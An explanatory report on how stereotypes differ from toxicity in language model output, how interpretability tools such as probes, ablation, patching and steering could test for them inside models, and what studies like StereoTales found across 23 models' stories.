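# Stereotypes in language model output, and whether methods for analysing toxicity inside models extend to them

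## Background: how researchers look for a property of text inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns from very large collections of human writing, and it picks up the insults and prejudices in that writing along with the grammar. Much of the research on harmful output deals with toxicity, which covers insults, threats, profanity and other text likely to make people leave a discussion. Stereotypes attribute traits, roles or behaviour to people because of the group they belong to. They are a different problem, partly because they are often worded politely.

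Researchers can study a property of text from outside a language model, by scoring what the model writes, or from inside, by examining the numbers it computes along the way. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) does both for toxicity and then relates the two measurements. The paper describes this method as suitable for any property of text and closes with a plan to apply it to "stereotypical formulations". That plan depends on four conditions: somebody can score texts for the property, the model's internal numbers encode that score, what they encode affects the output, and changing it changes the output as intended. Each condition needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one condition for evidence for another.

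### From text to hidden states to the next word

A model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. In an example from *PatchLens* by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

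Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, but not later ones. The other part, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms each hidden state separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state, so the hidden state at layer 20 is the token's original list of numbers plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) treats it as a channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Adding the results makes experiments convenient, because a researcher can subtract one contribution, or swap in another, and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

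After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. A standard formula then converts the scores to probabilities. At the default setting, a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The model makes such a prediction at every position in the text, but only the last one determines the continuation, because only the last token's hidden state is computed from the whole text. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

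A language model's hidden states contain information beyond its next-token prediction, according to the review of earlier work in *What do your logits know?* (2026). A model may represent that a prompt is insulting, or that it mentions a woman, even when the next word shows no sign of this.

### What training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given an insulting paragraph, it tends to produce more insults, because insulting paragraphs usually continue that way. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with suitable answers, so that it answers a question where a base model might add more questions. Developers usually combine this with training against harmful output, and the term "safety training" covers both.

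Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. To make a model less toxic, developers pair a clean continuation, marked as preferred, with a toxic one. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures these probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far from the original.

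DPO specifies which outputs should become more likely, but not how the inside of the model should change. After training, the model may no longer represent toxicity, or it may represent toxicity as before but the representation no longer affects its output. The two cases can look identical from the output alone.

### Reading a property with a linear probe

The simplest tool for looking inside a language model is the linear probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the language model's hidden states, without changing the language model. In a toy example, a language model's hidden states have two numbers instead of 4,096. Its last hidden state is (1, 3) after an insult and (0, 1) after a greeting. Human raters gave the insult a toxicity score of 0.7 and the greeting 0.2.

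A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. With the weights (0.1, 0.2) it predicts

insult: 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7

greeting: 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

which is exactly right both times. In practice a computer finds the weights by adjusting them until the predictions come as close as possible to the true scores. For a yes-or-no property a further function squeezes the result into a probability, the version that *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) sets out. Since a real text has many tokens, Waldis and colleagues average the hidden states of all of them at a given layer and probe the average. How well the predictions correlate with the true scores is their measure of encoding strength, that is, of how much the hidden states say about the property.

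However, a good correlation may overstate how well the hidden states represent the property. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any scores for 4,096 texts, even scores drawn at random. Testing the probe on new texts reveals this kind of overfitting, but the probe may still do well only by recognising words it has memorised as tending to go with high scores.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which measure how well a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by learning them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. Many researchers use a simpler version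 that assigns random labels to whole texts. Both versions favour simple probes, because a sufficiently flexible probe can work out a property by itself from almost any representation of the text.

A negative result from a linear probe is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the property may still be present at another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore calls a negative result weak evidence of absence.

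### Why a readable property may be an unused one

The toy model's next word can be either "stupid" or "kind". Unembedding computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so the score for "stupid" minus the score for "kind" is also a weighted sum of those numbers. Two models, A and B, could produce the same hidden states for the insult and the greeting but have different unembedding weights.

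In model A, the weights for the lead are (2, −1). The lead is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1 after the insult and 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 after the greeting, so "kind" scores higher by the same margin both times. In model B, the weights are (4, −1). The lead is +1 after the insult and −1 after the greeting, so "stupid" scores higher after the insult and "kind" scores higher after the greeting.

The probe cannot distinguish these models. Their hidden states are the same, so it gets the same perfect scores on both, but toxicity affects the next word only in model B. The insult's state differs from the greeting's by (1, 2), which is at a right angle to the weights (2, −1) that determine model A's next word. Model A's hidden states therefore contain information about toxicity that has no effect on its output.

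Researchers may be able to read a property from a model's hidden states even if the model does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) point out in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that training can leave models encoding properties that their task does not require. Conversely, a hidden state may influence the output even though a probe recovers little from it, a possibility that *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) discusses for models that process images.

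Probes are still useful despite these limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, recommends them for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and suggesting what to test next. A detector that only has to flag toxic text can work without any claim that the model uses the information the probe finds. Waldis and colleagues also explicitly acknowledge the gap between information being present and being used, and they want anyone who applies aligned probing to other properties to check for it.

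### Testing use by intervening

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and watch the output. Ablation means switching off a part of the model: a whole layer, a single component, or one direction in the hidden states. To remove the direction that a probe has found, they subtract from the hidden state h its component along the probe's weights w:

new h = h − (h · w / w · w) w

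Here h · w is the weighted sum from before, which is 0.7 for the insult, and w · w is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Their ratio is 14, so the amount to subtract is 14 × (0.1, 0.2) = (1.4, 2.8). This leaves (−0.4, 0.2), for which the probe returns zero.

| Hidden state | Probe score | Lead of "stupid" in model A | Lead of "stupid" in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, (0, 1) | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Insult, (1, 3) | 0.7 | −1 | +1 |
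| Insult after ablation, (−0.4, 0.2) | 0 | −1 | −1.8 |

Model A behaves as before and model B switches to "kind", so ablation reveals a difference between the models that the probe did not. Results from a real model are harder to interpret. If the output stays the same, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. If the output changes, the ablation may have damaged something else that lies in the same direction. Careful studies therefore ablate random parts of the same size for comparison and check that the model still produces well-formed output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does both.

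Activation patching replaces a hidden state, whereas ablation removes something from it. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token, then runs the second prompt with the saved state in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context, whereas ablation tests whether a part is necessary. In the toy example, copying the insult's state into the greeting's run moves model B's lead from −1 to +1 and leaves model A's at −1.

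A full map requires one patched run for every layer and token, which for 32 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens comes to 1,600 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also drives training. The backward pass yields the gradient, which specifies how much the output would change for a tiny change in each number of each hidden state. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), who apply the technique to stereotypes in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, compute

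estimated effect = gradient · (hidden state in one run − hidden state in the other)

For model B the gradient is (4, −1) and the difference between insult and greeting is (1, 2), so the estimate is 4 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 2, which equals the actual change from −1 to +1. The match is exact only because the toy output is a weighted sum. In a real model there are more layers between the patched state and the output, and the estimate can be wrong, so it is most useful for choosing where to run a real patch.

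### Finding features and steering with them

Every tool described so far needs a researcher who knows in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set. It is trained to rebuild hidden states accurately while keeping most features at zero. Suppose the set for the toy model consists of three directions, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The greeting is then (0, 1) alone, while the insult is (0, 1) plus (1, 2), so (1, 2) is a candidate for an "insult" feature.

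People or software name each feature in a separate step, by looking through the texts that activate it most strongly. Ideally each feature has one meaning, but Barez and colleagues list several ways this fails: a single concept can split across features, a narrow feature can absorb part of a broader one, and a second training run can yield a different set of features. Even a well-named feature shows only that the hidden state contains some information. Testing whether the model uses that information again requires ablation or steering.

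Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. A common method takes the average hidden state over examples of wanted behaviour, subtracts the average over unwanted examples, and adds the resulting vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden state at some layer. With one greeting and one insult as the examples, the vector is (0, 1) − (1, 3) = (−1, −2). Adding it at strength 1 to the insult's state produces the greeting's state, and model B then writes "kind", as model A would have done without steering.

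Of all these tools, steering comes closest to meeting the last of the four conditions, that changing what a model encodes changes its output as intended. But a single steering vector may shift several features at once, so a successful result shows that the vector influences the output without explaining how. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction found with one model or one kind of text may not work on another.

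## What makes a text stereotypical, and how that differs from being toxic

A linear probe learns to predict whatever scores researchers train it on. If raters give high "stereotype" scores mainly to rude texts, the probe will learn to detect rudeness, and its predictions may still correlate strongly with the scores. Extending toxicity analysis to stereotypes therefore starts with defining both terms precisely enough to classify individual sentences.

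### Stereotypes as beliefs about groups

Social psychologists locate stereotypes in people's minds. Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), in *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language*, describe a stereotype as the beliefs and expectations people have about what members of a social category are like and how they behave. They separate stereotypes from prejudice, which is a negative feeling towards a group, and from discrimination, which is treating or judging people by their group instead of by what is known about them as individuals. The three often occur together, but somebody can believe that Germans are punctual without disliking Germans or treating any German differently.

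A stereotype is the belief that members of a social group share certain traits, roles or behaviour because they belong to it. A stereotypical formulation is wording that states, implies or takes for granted such a belief. The words "because they belong to it" exclude remarks that happen to be about several members of a group. For example, "My three Dutch neighbours cycle to work" describes three people, whereas "The Dutch cycle everywhere" presents cycling as part of being Dutch.

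This definition does not require the trait to be bad. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, summarise the stereotype content model, which Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. The model places groups on two dimensions, warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and agency). People often see their own group as high on both and homeless people as low on both. Other groups get a mixed rating. Older people, for instance, are often stereotyped as warm but not very competent.

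A positive stereotype attributes a desirable trait to a group. Cignarella and colleagues list "Asian people are good at math" and "People with disabilities are always inspirational" among their examples. They count these as stereotypes because the statements assign fixed characteristics to individuals because of their group, which can limit people's opportunities even when the characteristic is flattering. For example, a teacher who believes the first statement may overlook an Asian student who needs help with math.

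### How wording carries a stereotype

The most direct way to express a stereotype is to join a group label to a trait, as in "Older employees struggle with technology". A label can also express a stereotype by itself, as when a writer calls a football crowd "hooligans" rather than "fans" or "supporters", or calls immigrants "parasites". Grammar also matters, because a noun assigns somebody to a kind instead of naming one quality among many, as an adjective does. In one experiment that Beukeboom and Burgers review, people who read that somebody was "a Jew" expected other typically Jewish habits more strongly than people who read that the person was "Jewish". In another, children aged five and seven thought a girl's fondness for carrots was more lasting if they heard that she was "a carrot eater" than if they heard that she ate carrots whenever she could.

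Generic sentences attribute a trait to a whole group without saying how many members have it. One boy who doesn't play with trucks refutes "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks". To test the effect of generic wording, researchers invented a group called Zarpies and introduced it to preschool children and adults in a picture book. Different versions of the book said "Zarpies hate ice cream", "This Zarpie hates ice cream" or "This hates ice cream". Participants who received the generic version were the most likely to expect the trait in new Zarpies and to regard it as innate and permanent. The "This Zarpie" version also led participants to see the group as having a fixed nature, though less than the generic version did and more than the version without a label. Participants had no prior beliefs about Zarpies, so the differences came from the wording.

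The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics are especially misleading when the trait is dangerous. People accept "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and they reject "Books are paperbacks" although about 70% of books are. A few cases are enough for people to accept a generic about a dangerous trait, provided they think members of the kind share some hidden nature. People don't conclude from one fatal accident that office chairs explode, but they may accept "Muslims are terrorists" after one attack. Leslie suggests using fewer generics about racial, ethnic and religious groups, and fewer labels for them.

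Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, agrees that people generalise in this way but doubts that avoiding generics would stop them. On Leslie's own account, a report of a single incident can be enough to prompt the generalisation. Saul recalls a shopkeeper who remarked that "many Asian men are abusive to women". The remark is not generic, and it is true, as it would be of men from any ethnic group. It still implies that being Asian has something to do with the abuse, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention ethnicity. Saul allows an exception for social scientists comparing groups to find out whether they differ.

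These two positions can be reconciled. The Zarpie experiments indicate that generics strengthen a stereotype, and the shopkeeper's remark shows that people can convey a stereotype without generics. A program that searched only for sentences of the form "Xs are ..." would miss that remark.

People also choose different words depending on whether somebody's behaviour fits a stereotype. They tend to describe expected behaviour abstractly, as a lasting trait ("the woman is emotional"), and unexpected behaviour concretely, as an event ("the man is crying"). According to Beukeboom and Burgers, speakers are more likely to explain unexpected behaviour ("because he has a rough day"), comment on it ironically, or describe it by negating what they expected ("the garbage man was not stupid"). Speakers may also mark the unexpected person with an extra word, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". Such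 wording presents the surgeon and the garbage man as exceptions, which leaves the stereotype intact.

Speakers often omit or barely mention what they assume their listeners already know, which Beukeboom and Burgers say includes shared stereotypes. Default roles in stories can work the same way, as when the surgeon is "he" and the nurse is "she" without comment. A single mention of a man crying or a male surgeon is weak evidence of a stereotype, because it may simply describe that person. Beukeboom and Burgers accordingly define linguistic bias as a systematic difference in how people word things, and some of these differences appear only across many texts. A program can look for signs that appear within a sentence, and *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* derives its indicators from Beukeboom and Burgers's framework.

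A text may also leave the reader to supply the stereotype. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The sentence makes no explicit claim about women's abilities, but it makes sense as an objection only if hiring more women would require lower standards. Most listeners therefore take it to imply that women are less qualified.

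Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to write out such inferences for 44,671 social media posts. The workers recorded separately whether a post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group. The writer of one post complains of being unable to pronounce Korean artists' names. The post is annotated as offensive but not meant to offend, and as implying that Korean people "have weird names". Such inferences also depend on who is speaking, so *COBRA Frames* (2023) has annotations explain the difference in social power between the speaker and the target group or listener.

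### Toxicity as an expected reaction

Much toxicity research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, an online service that scores comments for publishers and moderators. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make somebody leave the conversation. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) adopted this definition in *RealToxicityPrompts* for a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, which Waldis and colleagues later used for aligned probing. The definition concerns how people are likely to react to a comment, whereas a stereotype is a belief about a group.

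Readers react differently to the same text. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments they rated, and their judgments depended partly on their own experience of harassment. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult.

Perspective API reduces this variety to a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic. A score of 0.9 means that a comment is very probably toxic, not that it is extremely toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as toxic. Three of them checked the scores against their own judgment and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2, an early language model.

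Gehman and colleagues point out that toxicity detectors rely too much on individual words and overrate the toxicity of harmless statements that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". Scores for the same text also shift when the service's operators update it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that rescoring the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* moved about 10,000 of them from toxic to non-toxic, many containing words such as "black", "white" or "sex", while 232 moved the other way. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service shuts down after December 31, 2026, so future work will need another scorer.

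### How much depends on single words

Perspective API also scores narrower attributes. Waldis and colleagues use six scores: general toxicity, profanity, insult, sexually explicit content, identity attack and threat. To find out how far each depends on individual words, they score a prompt as a whole, score each of its words separately, and calculate

word sensitivity = score of the most toxic single word − score of the whole prompt

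The scores in these examples are invented. If "damn" alone scores 0.8 for profanity and "This damn printer works" scores 0.6, the word sensitivity is +0.2. If the highest-scoring word in "I know where your children go to school" scores 0.1 for threat and the whole sentence scores 0.6, the word sensitivity is −0.5. A positive value means that one word accounts for the sentence's score, and a negative value means that the score comes from the combination of words.

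Across about 22,000 prompts, Waldis and colleagues found positive averages for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit content, and averages near zero or negative for insult, identity attack and threat. An average near zero is weaker evidence of dependence on context than a clearly negative one, because threats and identity attacks are rare in these prompts (average scores of 0.04 and 0.06), and a prompt that contains neither will score close to zero both as a whole and word by word. Rarity alone does not explain the pattern, though, since sexually explicit content is almost as rare (0.08) and its average was positive.

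General toxicity doesn't depend only on bad words either. Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of profanities and slurs, then generated 25 continuations for each prompt. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell only from 48% to 43%.

Word sensitivity should usually be negative when it is calculated with a stereotype score instead of a toxicity score. In "Older employees struggle with technology", each word is harmless, and the stereotype lies in the connection between the group and the trait. Slurs and loaded labels such as "hooligans" are exceptions. In this respect, most stereotypes resemble threats more than profanity. Findings about threats inside a model are therefore probably a better guide to stereotypes than findings about profanity.

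### Seven test sentences

The sentences below are invented examples for testing both definitions. The verdicts come from applying the definitions by hand, not from a detector.

| Sentence | Toxic? | Stereotypical? |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot, and nobody wants you here." | Yes | No |
| "Pay your share, you stingy Scottish bastard." | Yes | Yes |
| "Our older colleagues are lovely, but older people do struggle with technology." | Hardly | Yes |
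| "Asian students are naturally good at mathematics." | No | Yes |
| "It is a myth that women are bad drivers." | No | No |
| "Most nurses in the United States are women." | No | No |
| "The surgeon picked up his scalpel while the nurse checked her notes." | No | Unclear from one sentence |

The first sentence attacks one person and involves no group. The second is both toxic and stereotypical. Without the word "stingy", it becomes "You Scottish bastard", which is still toxic and still uses the person's nationality as part of the insult, but no longer attributes a particular trait to Scots.

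The remark about older people combines warmth with low competence, a mixture the stereotype content model describes. Few readers would leave a discussion over it, although a sixty-year-old programmer might. The sentence about Asian students is even friendlier. The word "naturally" makes it a stronger stereotype because it presents the ability as innate.

The sentence about women drivers contains a complete stereotype but rejects it. It does not state, imply or take for granted that women drive badly, so it is not a stereotypical formulation. It argues against the belief by calling it a myth, unlike the sentence saying that the garbage man "was not stupid", which reveals that the writer expected him to be. Somebody who cares mainly about effects on readers might object to both sentences, because denying an association also repeats it.

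The sentence about nurses gives a proportion and attributes no trait to women. Adding "because women are naturally caring" would make it stereotypical. The same sentence, unchanged, could also be stereotypical as a reply to a man who has just said that he wants to be a nurse. It would then suggest that his sex counts against him, much as the shopkeeper's remark suggested that ethnicity mattered.

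Surgeons are stereotypically men and nurses are stereotypically women. A writer who gives surgeons and nurses either sex equally often would sometimes write a sentence with a male surgeon and a female nurse, and so would a writer who has never imagined a female surgeon. A rater who sees only that sentence cannot tell which of them wrote it.

### Where the two properties come apart

Toxicity depends far more on tone than stereotyping does. Rewriting "You stingy Scottish bastard" as "Scots are careful with their money" removes the insult but keeps the belief. Strong language does not make a text stereotypical, and it does not always make one offensive. *Social Bias Frames* includes an example post that praises a music video with an obscenity and is annotated as inoffensive. A stereotype also has to be about a group, even if the reader must work out which one, while abuse can be aimed at a single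 person or at nobody in particular.

Both properties depend on culture. How toxic a comment seems depends on readers' norms and experiences, whereas recognising an implied stereotype requires knowing which beliefs circulate in a society. Sap and colleagues mention a joke that an all-Muslim film was a "box office bomb", which makes sense only to readers who know the stereotype of Muslims as terrorists. They describe their view of bias as a US one and recruited annotators only in the United States and Canada, so they could easily have missed stereotypes familiar mainly elsewhere.

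Researchers also disagree about whether a belief must already be common to count as a stereotype. Cignarella and colleagues define stereotypes as "recurrent" associations, which would exclude "Zarpies hate ice cream" until the belief became common. A definition based on belief alone includes it from the start. A scorer using the narrower definition needs information about a culture's existing stereotypes, while one using the broader definition can also flag generalisations that nobody has made before. The broader definition suits language models better, since a model can produce a new generalisation about a group and repeat it to many users.

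Truth has little bearing on toxicity, since an accurate insult is still rude. Its relation to stereotypes is less simple. "Half of all nurses in the United States are men" is false but attributes nothing to men or women as such, while the shopkeeper's remark was true and still conveyed a stereotype. Generic sentences are also hard to refute because they tolerate exceptions. Fact-checking can therefore show whether a text's figures are right, but not whether the text is stereotypical.

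### Whether stereotyping is a kind of toxicity

Some researchers may prefer to treat stereotyping as another attribute of toxicity. Identity attack already covers hostility towards people because of who they are, and such hostility often includes a stereotype, as in the Scottish example. The existing attributes also differ from one another, so a stereotype attribute would not have to resemble profanity to be included. Waldis and colleagues found strong correlations between the scores for general toxicity, profanity and insult, but only weak ones between those three and identity attack, threat or sexually explicit content.

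The definition of toxicity could also cover some polite stereotypes. An assumption may seem trivial to most people, but someone who meets it every week may well leave the discussion. Cignarella and colleagues give another reason to study stereotypes and toxicity together. They regard stereotypes as a foundation of hate speech, and see detecting them as a way to catch bias before it turns into hate or violence. If they are right, stereotypes help to cause toxicity, but need not be toxic themselves.

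Flattering stereotypes and default roles are the main difficulty for this view, since most readers have no reason to leave a discussion over them. Cignarella and colleagues contrast hate speech, which is often openly hostile, with stereotypes, which can be implicit and socially accepted. As a stereotype becomes more widely shared, fewer readers object to it, so its toxicity may fall while its influence grows.

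Raters also need to be asked different questions about toxicity and stereotyping. Two people who react differently to a comment can both report their reactions correctly, and averaging their ratings gives a fair estimate of how an audience would respond. Whether a sentence attributes a trait to a group depends on its meaning, and a rater who takes no offence can still get it wrong. The second question is not easier in practice. Sap and colleagues' annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive and 74% on whether it had implications for a group.

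On balance, the case for including stereotypes in toxicity shows only that the two overlap when stereotypes are hostile. Using toxicity scores to measure stereotyping might flag "I'm a gay man" and would miss "Asian students are naturally good at mathematics". Even annotation designed to capture stereotypes can miss flattering ones. Sap and colleagues' workers answered the question about groups only if they had first judged a post to be at least potentially offensive, so a worker who found a flattering generalisation inoffensive never recorded the stereotype.

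## How stereotypes appear in what current models write

A single story with a male surgeon and a female nurse is weak evidence about its writer, but a hundred are much stronger evidence. Language models can write thousands of stories on request, so researchers can look for stereotypes in patterns across them, even when each story is polite and makes no general claim about anyone.

An implicit test measures stereotypes in what a model writes rather than in its answers to direct questions about them. Models that do well on other kinds of test can still do badly on this one. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scores 99.7% on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, but its stories link Jewish characters with finance and Christian characters with little schooling.

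*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) compared how two OpenAI models described people of different races and genders by counting which words were more frequent for each group than for a reference group. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) took its prompts from studies of search engine autocompletion and its text-generation settings from toxicity research. The researchers had seven open models complete questions that began with, for example, "Why are" and the name of a group. With 12 beginnings and 171 groups, six models wrote at most 12 completions each that a toxicity classifier flagged, and the seventh, Falcon, wrote 162. When the researchers removed the chat formatting that tells a model it is answering a user, the six wrote between 106 and 155 flagged completions each. One question Llama-2 completed without that formatting was why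 Asian people are "so good at math", which is a stereotype but hardly toxic.

### From stories to tables

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models that were in use in spring 2026 write about 650,000 stories. They counted which traits the models gave to which characters, rather than looking for toxic wording. Six of the seven authors work at Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits if models need it. The team has released the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the counts.

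The researchers prompted each model to write stories of about 200 words, specifying one attribute of the main character and one situation for each story. The 19 attributes, which include age, gender, religion, income and housing, have 79 possible values in total, and the 36 situations range from playing chess to going to jail. Combining every value with every situation gives 2,844 stories per model and language. The researchers used ten languages, and native speakers translated the prompts.

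The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out about the character. If a prompt specifies a non-binary person going to a concert, for example, the model adds a job, an education and perhaps a religion. Because the instructions explicitly encourage such details, the stories contain more demographic information than most fiction, and the results do not show how often the same associations appear in everyday use.

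Three smaller language models then read every story and picked the character's attributes from fixed lists. The researchers used the majority answer, or "unknown" if the three disagreed or the text gave no evidence. They checked 30 English and French stories by hand and agreed with the resulting labels on 86.5% of the attributes. In 8.7% of cases the label was "unknown" where a person saw a value, and in 4.8% it was a different value. They did not check stories in the other eight languages by hand.

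### Lift, with a worked example

Le Jeune and colleagues make a contingency table for each model and each pair of attributes, counting how often each value in the prompt occurs with each value the model added. The table below shows these counts for 300 invented stories by one model, with all non-administrative jobs in a single column.

| Character in the prompt | Administrative job | Other job | Total |
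|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Man | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| All | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Nobody could object to any of the 24 stories about women in administration. One woman runs the front desk of a clinic, another manages a school's payroll, and both are good at their work. An editor who read the stories one at a time would approve all of them. The stereotype appears only in the totals, and lift measures it:

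lift = share of the group's stories with the attribute / share of all stories with the attribute

Women have an administrative job in 24% of their stories, compared with 10% of all stories, so the lift is 0.24 / 0.10 = 2.4. The lift is 0.4 for men and 0.2 for non-binary people. If gender made no difference, all three lifts would be 1.

Le Jeune and colleagues keep an association only if its lift is at least 2, meaning the attribute is at least twice as common in the group as overall. The imbalance must also be unlikely to arise by chance, which they check using Fisher's exact test with corrections for the large number of tests. The two attributes must also be fairly strongly related in the table as a whole. They measure this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. It is about 0.32 for the invented table, just above the 0.3 they require for a table with two columns, so the link between women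 and administrative jobs would count. If the numbers had been 18, 8 and 4, the lift would have been 1.8 and they would have excluded the link.

Lift also misses some traits that a model assigns to most characters, because it measures only how much more often a group gets a trait than characters do overall. If a model gave 60% of all its characters a low income, no group could reach a lift of 2 for poverty, because even a group that was always poor would have a lift of only 100 / 60, or about 1.7.

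### Which associations people call harmful

Many associations that pass these tests are unobjectionable. For example, models write children as students and retired people as old. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association "reinforces a harmful stereotype". The participants answered on a five-point scale and saw only the associations, not the stories. Each of the 1,580 associations received about eight ratings, and the researchers classed it as harmful if the median was at least 4 ("agree").

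Nearly 90% of the raters were White, and all lived in one country. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose a uniform panel for a consistent point of reference, and accept that it will overlook stereotypes familiar only elsewhere. Their counts of harmful associations are therefore probably too low, especially for stories in languages other than English.

Counting only harmful stereotypes lowers the counts further, since a stereotype can be flattering. For example, six models gave characters from sub-Saharan Africa jobs in science and technology disproportionately often. The raters found almost nothing wrong with this, so it counts as benign, although it also assigns people a role because of where they come from.

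### What the models had in common

Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations and about 200 benign ones. Overall, 15% of the associations were harmful. The table lists some of these, with the raters' majority opinion on whether each pattern is common in real-world data.

| Fixed in the prompt | Added by the model | Models (of 23) | Frequent in reality, according to raters? |
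|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts or creative industries | 23 | Yes |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | Yes |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | Yes |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | Yes |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | No |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | No |
| Woman | Administrative or support job | 3 | Yes |
| Basic education | Muslim | 1 | No |

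The main text of *StereoTales* reports that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, but its appendix gives the share as a fifth. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the overlap to similar training data and safety training. This is plausible, since the models come from ten different developers, but the study did not examine any training data.

Larger models did no better, with a median of 34 harmful associations for small models, 30 for medium-sized ones and 33 for large ones. Models that users prefer in side-by-side comparisons had somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models, possibly because they follow the instruction to reveal a character's background more fully, which gives the tests more to count. Google's models had 35 to 45 harmful associations each, OpenAI's 22 to 33 and Anthropic's 21 to 38, but most developers had too few models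 tested for a meaningful comparison.

The researchers also asked the 23 models the same questions. The models' average ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62. Compared with people, models underrated the harm in associations involving age, religion, immigration, education and income, and slightly overrated it for gender. Education and income are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a model that checked its own stories would underrate the harm in some of the associations that most need checking.

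### How much the language of the prompt matters

The language of a prompt affects where the characters in a model's stories come from. Among characters with a known origin, 84% are South Asian in Hindi stories and 67% are Latin American in Spanish stories. This changes how common each trait is overall, which in turn changes the lift, so Le Jeune and colleagues drop the lift threshold when they compare languages.

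About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English stories, Latin American immigrants tended to have little education, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages that the authors connect with developing countries. Only a few, such as the association between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages. French, Italian and Dutch stories shared an unusually large number of these associations. Since Dutch is Germanic and the other two are Romance, the authors suggest that the overlap reflects a shared culture rather than related grammar or vocabulary.

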